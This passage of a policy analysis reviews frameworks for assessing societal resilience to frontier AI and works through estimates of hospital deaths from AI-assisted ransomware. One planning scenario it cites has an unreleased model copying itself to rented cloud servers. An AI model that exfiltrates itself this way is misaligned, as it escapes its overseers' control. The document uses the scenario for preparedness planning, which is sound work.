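All four suggestions would have made sense before frontier AI existed. That isn't a fault in itself, since a stockpile works equally well whether or not AI helped design the attack. But the trial's best evidence of dependence on technology appears only as background. In 2021 Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days, disrupting public health messages during the pandemic. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than A$1 billion. SCAF has no indicator for dependence on a single foreign supplier, so neither event affected the assessment. The assessment was also unaffected by the finding that, by April 2025, 44% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or intended to, up from 35% a year earlier.

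### The baseline problem

Gandhi and colleagues did not try to calculate a total score. They wanted to explore what data existed, and they could not say whether a given value was adequate because they had neither a defined target nor figures for other countries.

International rankings do not solve this problem, because a high rank may mean only that most other countries are worse. Australia ranked second in the world for its controls on research that could be misused, but it received only half the available marks. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the government's own requirements.

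Many of the trial's inputs were rankings or composite scores of this kind. About ten values came from the GHS Index, which had a mixed record in the pandemic. INFORM's auditors also warn against building an index from other indices. Gandhi and colleagues recognised that these sources made their analysis relative, even though they did not compare countries themselves.

Averages aren't much better as a baseline, because a country can match the average and still run out of hospital beds. Suppose an attack put one person in 2,000 in hospital at the same time, which would take 0.5 beds per 1,000 people, and 10% of beds were free. Australia would have 0.25 free beds per 1,000 people, half of what it needed. A country with the OECD average would have 0.46, also too few. Comparing Australia's beds with the number needed in an attack is therefore more informative than comparing them with the average.

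Two later projects each supply part of what was missing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Published rules determine which of five tiers a country falls into on each indicator. For example, to reach the top tier for safety testing, a country needs institutions that have published the results of attacks on specific models and of tests on whole systems or agents. It also needs arrangements for assessing models before release. The researchers publish no totals or country rankings.

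About two thirds of the countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting standards, but only about 40% did for responding to incidents and about a quarter for reporting them. The rules for assigning tiers are fixed, so a country's result does not depend on how others performed. The results describe laws, institutions and official actions, and a country could have all of these while its hospitals remained easy to attack. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, which favours governments that publish a lot.

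Some of the rules also favour countries that have had a problem. A country can reach either of the top two tiers for controlling how companies deploy AI only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. A country where no system had needed this could not qualify, however good its authorities' powers were.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues instead start from scenarios and work out what capabilities a government would need. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need, without estimating how likely the event is. The team judges whether each capability applies to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace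 it. The team then rates its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

The team's scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological attacks, concentration of power and loss of control. An assessment can therefore include loss of control if the assessors define it by the response it requires. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute. A government with 11 of the 12 would get a high average but might still fail, so the team uses sets of conditions instead of a composite score to decide which capabilities to include.

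Mengesha and colleagues present these results as an illustration. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did not examine any government's actual capabilities. Even so, their method suggests the best solution to the baseline problem, which is to choose a scenario, work out what a society would need to get through it, and then measure how much of that the society has.

### Microsoft's public documents

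With SCAF, Gandhi and colleagues wanted companies to take a society's resilience into account when they release AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts SCAF to examine how a company that supplies AI agents makes society more or less resilient.

They took their indicators mainly from a guide to managing the risks of AI agents, published by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They sorted the guide's high-priority actions by whether each mainly affected background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, then grouped similar actions into indicators. The guide had little on vulnerability or lasting social change, so they added indicators for how widely a company deploys its agents and whether it provides AI tools for defence.

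The result was 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. Equal weighting would give adaptive capacity half the total weight. This would reflect the guide's focus on prevention, not evidence that prevention matters more than recovery.

Before choosing a company, the team searched governance documents from 201 companies for terms related to AI agents, then read the documents from the six companies with the most matches. They chose Microsoft because its agents reach many businesses and governments and because it publishes an unusual amount about them. They expected gaps to be harder to find there, which would make any gaps they found more significant.

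They then searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the passages they found and kept 142 that matched an indicator. For each indicator, they described whether Microsoft had made a firm commitment, expressed a hope or passed the responsibility to its customers, but they did not turn these findings into a score. They suggest that a later scorecard could use the percentage of recommended actions a company covers, with 10–30% counting as "light" coverage.

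The indicators with the most matching passages were not necessarily those on which Microsoft had promised most.

| Indicator | Passages | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | 25 | Models at the highest risk level get further review, with no outright ban on deployment |
| Scope of autonomy | 23 | Microsoft encourages customers to move from assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers" |
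| Logging of agents' behaviour | 19 | Strong evidence of logs and audit trails |
| Repair of errors | 15 | Mostly repairs to software, with no commitment to compensate people harmed |

Simons and colleagues suggest that the density of evidence might show where governance fits a company's product line. The table gives a reason not to use density as a score, since 25 passages about thresholds contained no limit that Microsoft had promised not to cross.

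Coverage was strongest for verifying agents' identities, testing their abilities and selling security products, and weakest for firm limits, emergency shutdown, compensation and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, because the well-covered measures help sell products and the others could cost money or invite blame. This is plausible, but they assessed only one company, so they cannot show that others follow the same pattern.

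Public documents also cannot show whether Microsoft carries out the measures it describes, and it may have measures it does not describe. Simons and colleagues assume that undocumented measures are less likely to be in place. This assumption is reasonable for a compensation scheme, which is of little use if nobody knows about it, but less so for security measures, which a company may have good reason to keep secret. A company could also improve its apparent coverage simply by publishing more.

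A company can also define its own terms in these documents. Microsoft reported that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunctions or problems during benign use, but the value of that statement depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident. The documents say a lot about plans to spread agents through offices but give little concrete information about safety-critical settings, where a failure would do most harm to society.

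### Setting a model's safeguards by country

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use SCAF to adjust a model's safeguards to the places where people use it. A model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority in a country with strong cyber defences. Where defences are weak, the developer could test the model more thoroughly or make it refuse more requests. This makes some sense, because the same attack does more damage where hospitals have no backups.

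The main objection is that attackers and victims are often in different countries. Suppose 100 criminals each make one request to an AI company's model for help attacking hospitals in a poorly defended country, and only ten of them live there. The company could set the model to refuse 80% of such requests everywhere, or 80% in that country and 20% elsewhere.

| Policy | Criminals refused |
|---|---|
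| Refuse 80% everywhere | 80 |
| Refuse 80% in the poorly defended country and 20% elsewhere | 26 |
| The same, but local criminals disguise their location | 20 |

Strict rules in the vulnerable country would do little to protect it, because most of its attackers would be using the model under looser rules elsewhere. Safeguards against cross-border attacks should therefore depend on the weakest society that a model's users can reach, not on where those users are. These safeguards would not restrain anyone who had downloaded an open model and could remove its refusals.

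Stricter rules could also harm the people they are meant to protect. A request to find flaws in a hospital's software may come from an attacker or from the hospital's own security staff, and the model may be unable to tell which. The country with the fewest specialists would get the least help from AI with its defense. Its government would also have a reason to exaggerate its readiness in order to get a more useful model.

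Country-specific rules make more sense when the harm stays close to the user. For example, before an AI company let its agents run part of a hospital or a water system, it could require proof that staff could take over manually. Checking each facility would be better than relying on a national score, because standards vary widely within a country.

Gandhi and colleagues' other main proposal, to use SCAF for planning public policy, is easier to defend. They describe SCAF as a preliminary input to wider assessments. A government can introduce DNA screening without knowing its country's total score or proving that the country is less resilient than its neighbours. The evidence is too weak for a company to relax a safeguard because of SCAF.

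### The case for resilience as a national advantage

Governments also need a reason to pay for improvements. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) offers one based on competition between countries. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson argues that if AI makes such accidents routine, the country that gains most will be the one with the most benefit left after paying for the damage, which may not be the country that developed the best AI first.

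Jackson describes four scenarios, from a large net benefit to a large net cost, and draws notional graphs for the middle two. In both, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower costs eventually does better than the country that got it first. Jackson gives no figures for the benefits or the head start, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table assumes that AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year and that the second country starts five years later.

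| Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 16 years |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience decides the race only if the damage from AI is nearly as large as the benefits, or larger. In the middle row, resilience saves the runner-up 4.5 a year, so the advantage would disappear if spare equipment and drills cost more than that. Jackson acknowledges that keeping manual systems alongside AI can be expensive but does not include this cost in the illustration.

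Jackson therefore argues for taking resilience seriously but does not provide evidence that it brings benefits. The argument still fills a gap in national strategies, because Jackson finds that the plans of the United States, China and the European Commission all address AI risk but do not treat the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

Jackson also points out that one firm's careless use of AI can harm others connected to it, so a company may hesitate to protect itself if its suppliers don't protect themselves. A country's average scores would not show which firms put others at risk in this way.

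Several of Jackson's recommendations could become indicators. Assessors could check whether a power company can return to manual operation, whether a data centre can stop one customer's AI system without shutting down everyone else's, and whether local officials have the legal authority to order that shutdown. These indicators would be more specific to AI than most of what Gandhi and colleagues measured in Australia, and a drill could test all three.

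### Agreement between assessors and prediction of harm

Neither trial tested whether independent assessors would reach the same results. An assessor would have called Australia's cybersecurity excellent based on the International Telecommunication Union's rating, but poor based on government bodies' compliance. The Microsoft study contains a similar conflict. Its summary reports that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but its table of evidence lists a Microsoft product that detects and stops agents' risky actions while they are running. The team may have thought this was not enough to count, but a second assessor might have disagreed.

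Simons and colleagues leave this test to future work. A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading, because two people who approve most things will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors each judge that a company covers 12 of the 16 indicators, and they agree on 12 of the 16. They agree 75% of the time, but chance would produce 62.5% agreement (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Kappa is therefore 0.33, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Builders of an index would need to rewrite its rules before comparing companies whose results differed by one or two indicators.

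The trials covered only one country and one company, so they also could not test whether their indicators predict harm. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less severe incidents involving agents. Such a study would have to account for differences between companies in use and disclosure.

Countries would be harder to test because there are so few. With 24 countries, as in the World Internet Conference's sample, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and differences in income could easily produce one that large. Hospitals would make a better test because a single country may have hundreds of them under the same laws. Researchers could compare each hospital's indicators with how long it took to recover from an outage.

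## A worked indicator set for AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals

American hospitals are a practical place to try the method because there are thousands of them and researchers have measured how cyberattacks affect their patients. The indicator set in this section is only an illustration. Its figures come from different years and some are assumptions, so the results are not reliable enough for setting budgets.

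The indicators measure patient deaths after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them. Hospitals often have to turn people away during such outages. In November 2026, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverted ambulances and postponed non-urgent care (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). Criminals have also begun to automate ransomware with AI. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes one such campaign against schools.

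### How many patients die because of an attack

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. They studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began.

Comparing these patients with people who had recently gone home would be misleading, because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker. Even at hospitals that were not attacked, they were about 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital. So Neprash and colleagues made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals to isolate the effect of the attack. They also repeated the analysis using hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. The confidence intervals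 in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Compared with similar hospitals | Compared with hospitals attacked later |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of patients who died in hospital | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Increase due to the attack, in percentage points | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.41 to 2.13 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Relative increase | 34% | 38% |

The design is strong because nothing the researchers measured about a hospital predicted which week criminals would attack it. The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, put the increase at 0.77 points with the first comparison group and 1.2 with the second. It found no similar increase in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during an attack might have died within weeks anyway, or the data may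 have been too noisy to reveal a longer-term effect.

In the first week of an attack, attacked hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients, and nearby hospitals took in most of those who went elsewhere. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in those nearby hospitals. But AllMind's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack* cites a study of one attack in which cardiac arrest patients' odds of surviving without severe brain damage fell by almost 90% at nearby hospitals. Both findings could be right, since cardiac arrests are rare and a few minutes' delay matters far more for them than for most other conditions.

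### Choosing the indicators

Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with usable detailed indicators, so a set like this has to draw on scattered sources. The security company Emsisoft counted 46 American hospital systems, comprising 141 hospitals, that suffered ransomware attacks in 2023. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, after an attack disabled Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the country. Of those hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported in 2023 that 96% of hospitals said they were using outdated systems or software with known flaws.

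The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of the longest security tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A blank value in the table marks a figure that the set needs but does not have.

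| Part | Indicator and unit | Latest value | Source | Worse when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hospitals in systems hit by ransomware, per year | 141 (2023) | Emsisoft | Higher | One attack on a large chain can double it |
| Hazard | Doubling time of the cyber tasks AI can complete, in months | 4.7 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | Lower | Test tasks differ from real hospital networks |
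| Hazard | Successful attacks that would have failed without AI, % | | | Higher | Needs a comparison without AI |
| Exposure | Hospitals where one supplier's failure affected care, % | 74 (March 2024) | American Hospital Association | Higher | Covers a single supplier |
| Exposure | Medicare patients in a hospital when an attack starts | About 40 (2016–2021) | Calculated below | Higher | Leaves out younger patients |
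| Vulnerability | Hospitals using outdated or flawed software, % | 96 (2023) | HHS | Higher | Barely distinguishes one hospital from another |
| Vulnerability | Time to install an urgent security fix, in days | | | Higher | Varies between machines in one hospital |
| Coping capacity | Time until patient numbers recover, in weeks | 2–3 (2016–2021) | McGlave and colleagues | Higher | Patients may return before all the computers work |
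| Coping capacity | Hospitals that have practised three days without computers, % | | | Lower | A drill can be held badly |

Even counts of attacked hospitals can differ, depending on whether they include attacks that the hospital has not confirmed. In September 2026, a criminal group claimed to have attacked Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri. The hospital had an outage but had not confirmed ransomware or data theft, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026).

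The blank in the third row is the most serious. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) cannot fill it, because that figure may include attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

### The profile without a total

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk need not be expressed as a single value and warns against settling too early on simplified scores. A profile with a separate limit for each part of risk avoids such scores. In the next table, the first three limits are invented. The fourth comes from a rule HHS proposed in January 2025, which would require hospitals to have procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours.

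| Part | Limit | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No more hospitals hit than in the year before | 141, down from as many as 290 | Passes |
| Exposure | No supplier's failure affects care at more than 25% of hospitals | 74% | Fails |
| Vulnerability | Fewer than 10% of hospitals use outdated or flawed software | 96% | Fails |
| Coping capacity | Recovery within 72 hours | 2–3 weeks | Probably fails |

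The pass on hazard is misleading. Emsisoft's figure for 2022 was high because criminals attacked one very large hospital chain, and some of its hospitals may not have been disrupted. The number of hospital systems attacked rose from 25 in 2022 to 46 in 2023, so the result would have been a failure if the indicator had counted systems instead of hospitals. The result for coping capacity is only probable because the limit refers to computers, while the figure refers to patient numbers.

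Despite these problems, the profile points to specific remedies: backup suppliers for exposure, newer software for vulnerability and drills for coping capacity.

### Expected deaths in a year

The second way to combine the figures is to estimate how many patients die because of ransomware in an average year:

Expected deaths = hospitals attacked × Medicare patients inside × added chance of death × adjustment for other patients

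The low value for hospitals attacked is 27 a year, the average based on the 163 attacked hospitals that McGlave and colleagues recorded for 2016–2021. The central and high values are Emsisoft's figures of 141 and 290.

The central value of 40 Medicare patients inside a hospital is the midpoint of two estimates. The first uses the Medicare researchers' earlier estimate, quoted in ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in those six years. Dividing these deaths by the working paper's effects of 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points gives about 5,500 patients, or 34 per attacked hospital. The second uses the average attacked hospital's 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019. If each patient stayed five days, about 46 would have been there at any time.

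The added chance of death comes from Neprash and colleagues, and its low and high values are the ends of their confidence intervals. The last factor, which adjusts for patients outside Medicare, is an assumption. These patients are left out of the low value, raise the total by half in the middle value, and double it in the high value. Most of them are younger than Medicare patients and less likely to die.

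| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals attacked per year | 27 | 141 | 290 |
| × Medicare patients inside each | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| × Added chance of death | 0.0041 | 0.0127 | 0.0228 |
| × Adjustment for other patients | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| = Expected deaths per year | 4 | 107 | 608 |

The high result is about 160 times the low one. Both are unlikely, because all four factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The number of attacked hospitals varies by a factor of 11 and the added chance of death by a factor of nearly six, so a reliable national count of attacks would narrow the range more than better data on any other factor.

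The calculation leaves out patients admitted during the first week of an attack. McGlave and colleagues found that these patients' chance of dying in hospital rose by about half a percentage point, and including them would increase the central estimate by roughly half. But hospitals change which patients they admit during an attack, so the rise is harder to attribute to the attack itself.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends placing new and rare risks in broad bands, each perhaps ten times the one before, instead of giving exact probabilities. This suits the hospital example because the central estimate of 107 is more precise than the data can support. "Probably tens or hundreds of deaths a year" would be a fairer summary.

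Analysts could estimate financial losses in the same way. McGlave and colleagues calculated that an attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, which comes to $212 million a year for 141 hospitals. Much of this is a transfer to neighbouring hospitals, which earn money by treating the displaced patients. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports an IBM figure that would give $305 million for 46 hospital systems, but a data breach does not always involve an outage. Analysts should keep financial losses separate from deaths, because adding the two would require putting a price on a life.

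### The difference AI makes

Nearly all the figures in the calculation date from before criminals made wide use of capable AI, so the result is a rough estimate of the deaths without it. If AI multiplied the number of hospitals attacked by *m* and changed nothing else, its contribution would be:

Extra deaths due to AI = deaths without AI × (*m* − 1)

Nobody has measured *m* for hospitals. Three studies of other attacks give some idea of its possible size.

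The lowest estimate comes from a randomised trial. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a series of security challenges and let half the people use AI. The trial found little evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training, but nearly everyone failed the harder ones. This supports a multiplier close to 1 for unskilled attackers using 2025 models, but it is weak evidence about current models. If the pace the AI Security Institute measured has continued, the tasks AI can complete have doubled in length about three times since the newest model in the trial came out. Half the participants with AI also had requests refused, which would be less of an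 obstacle for criminals using a modified open model.

The SaferAI group's nine models of cyber risk suggest a somewhat higher figure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For ransomware against small firms, their estimate without AI is:

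10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for the small-firm model. For the other eight models, the team used a language model to play five experts, after also testing this method on small firms. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values were 12 groups and 215 attempts each. That gives 2,580 attempts instead of 2,000, about 30% more. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, so the ratio of 1.3 is only a rough guide to *m*.

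The simulated experts also seem to have been cautious. Their estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected total losses to increase much more, in some cases more than ten times as much. Even the simulated estimates were very uncertain, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

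GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* provides the highest figures. In a small survey, security experts and forecasters raised their median estimate of yearly damage two- to fivefold when they assumed that AI would let many more attackers build destructive programs that spread from computer to computer. The estimate is conditional and concerns a different kind of attack, so applying it to hospitals is an assumption.

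AI could also reduce the number of successful attacks if it helped hospitals find and fix flaws faster than criminals could exploit them. The first row of the table includes this possibility.

| Multiplier | Basis | Extra deaths, low estimate | Extra deaths, central estimate | Extra deaths, high estimate | AI's share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Assumes AI helps defenders more | −1 | −21 | −122 | None |
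| 1 | Aguirre and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.3 | Murray and colleagues | 1 | 32 | 182 | 23% |
| 2 | GovAI, low end | 4 | 107 | 608 | 50% |
| 5 | GovAI, high end | 15 | 430 | 2,430 | 80% |

In the central column, AI could prevent about 20 deaths a year or cause more than 400, depending on the multiplier. The estimates vary even more across columns than across rows, so uncertainty about ransomware itself is at least as great a problem as uncertainty about AI. AI's share of the deaths (last column) depends only on the multiplier, so better hospital records would improve the estimate of total deaths but could not by themselves show how many were due to AI.

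The highest figure also gives reason to doubt simple multiplication. It would require attacks on 1,450 hospitals a year, nearly a quarter of all US hospitals. Hospitals and the government would surely change their defences long before attacks reached that number. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their models hold defences constant, treat the factors as independent and have not yet been checked against real incidents.

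A critic who commented on that article thought it would be better to ask experts directly for the total damage, because they could allow for reactions such as more criminals attempting attacks that had become more profitable, and victims then spending more on security. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that estimating each factor separately shows where they disagree. They had not tested which approach is more accurate and hoped to try both. It would be sensible to use both for hospitals, because a large gap between the two answers would show that the model had left out something important.

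### Which figures would change a decision

Only some decisions depend on knowing AI's contribution. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacked hospitals to 282, but drills and paper records halve the added chance of death at each one. The central estimate stays at 107 (282 × 40 × 0.00635 × 1.5). HHS could justify paying for those drills without knowing the multiplier, since they would save lives at any level of attack. An AI developer deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know the multiplier, because the benefit of a restriction depends on how many attacks the model would otherwise add.

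| Indicator | Who would use it | Decision | How often to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability in cyber tests | AI developers and government testers | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards | At every major release |
| Attacks that would have failed without AI | AI developers and lawmakers | Whether restrictions on models are worth their cost | Every six months |
| Hospitals attacked | HHS | How many response teams to fund | Every three months |
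| Hospitals that depend on one supplier | HHS and hospital chains | Which suppliers need a tested backup | Every year and after mergers |
| Time to install urgent fixes | Hospital managers | Which machines to repair or disconnect first | Every month |
| Hospitals that have practised without computers | State emergency planners | Where to hold drills | Every year |
| Added chance of death | Congress and HHS | Whether to make security standards compulsory | Every few years |

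If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Expert estimates are hard to update at that pace. The SaferAI group needed eight weeks and $10,000 to get human estimates for one scenario, and task length would have grown by about 30% in that time. A practical compromise would be to rerun the tests for each new model and consult the experts again only when the results pass a level agreed in advance.

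The share of hospitals with outdated or flawed software would change few decisions, because HHS could not use a figure of 96% to decide which hospitals to help first. It would be more useful to count the machines at each hospital that run such software and are needed for emergency care.

The added chance of death changes slowly, but the existing estimate may not apply to small rural hospitals. Only 7% of the attacked hospitals in the Medicare study belonged to the official category of small, mostly rural hospitals, compared with 20% of the similar hospitals that were not attacked. Rural patients may also have a long drive to the next hospital if theirs shuts down. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. If it finds that attacks on these hospitals are deadlier,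 HHS would have a reason to protect them first, even if criminals attack them less often.
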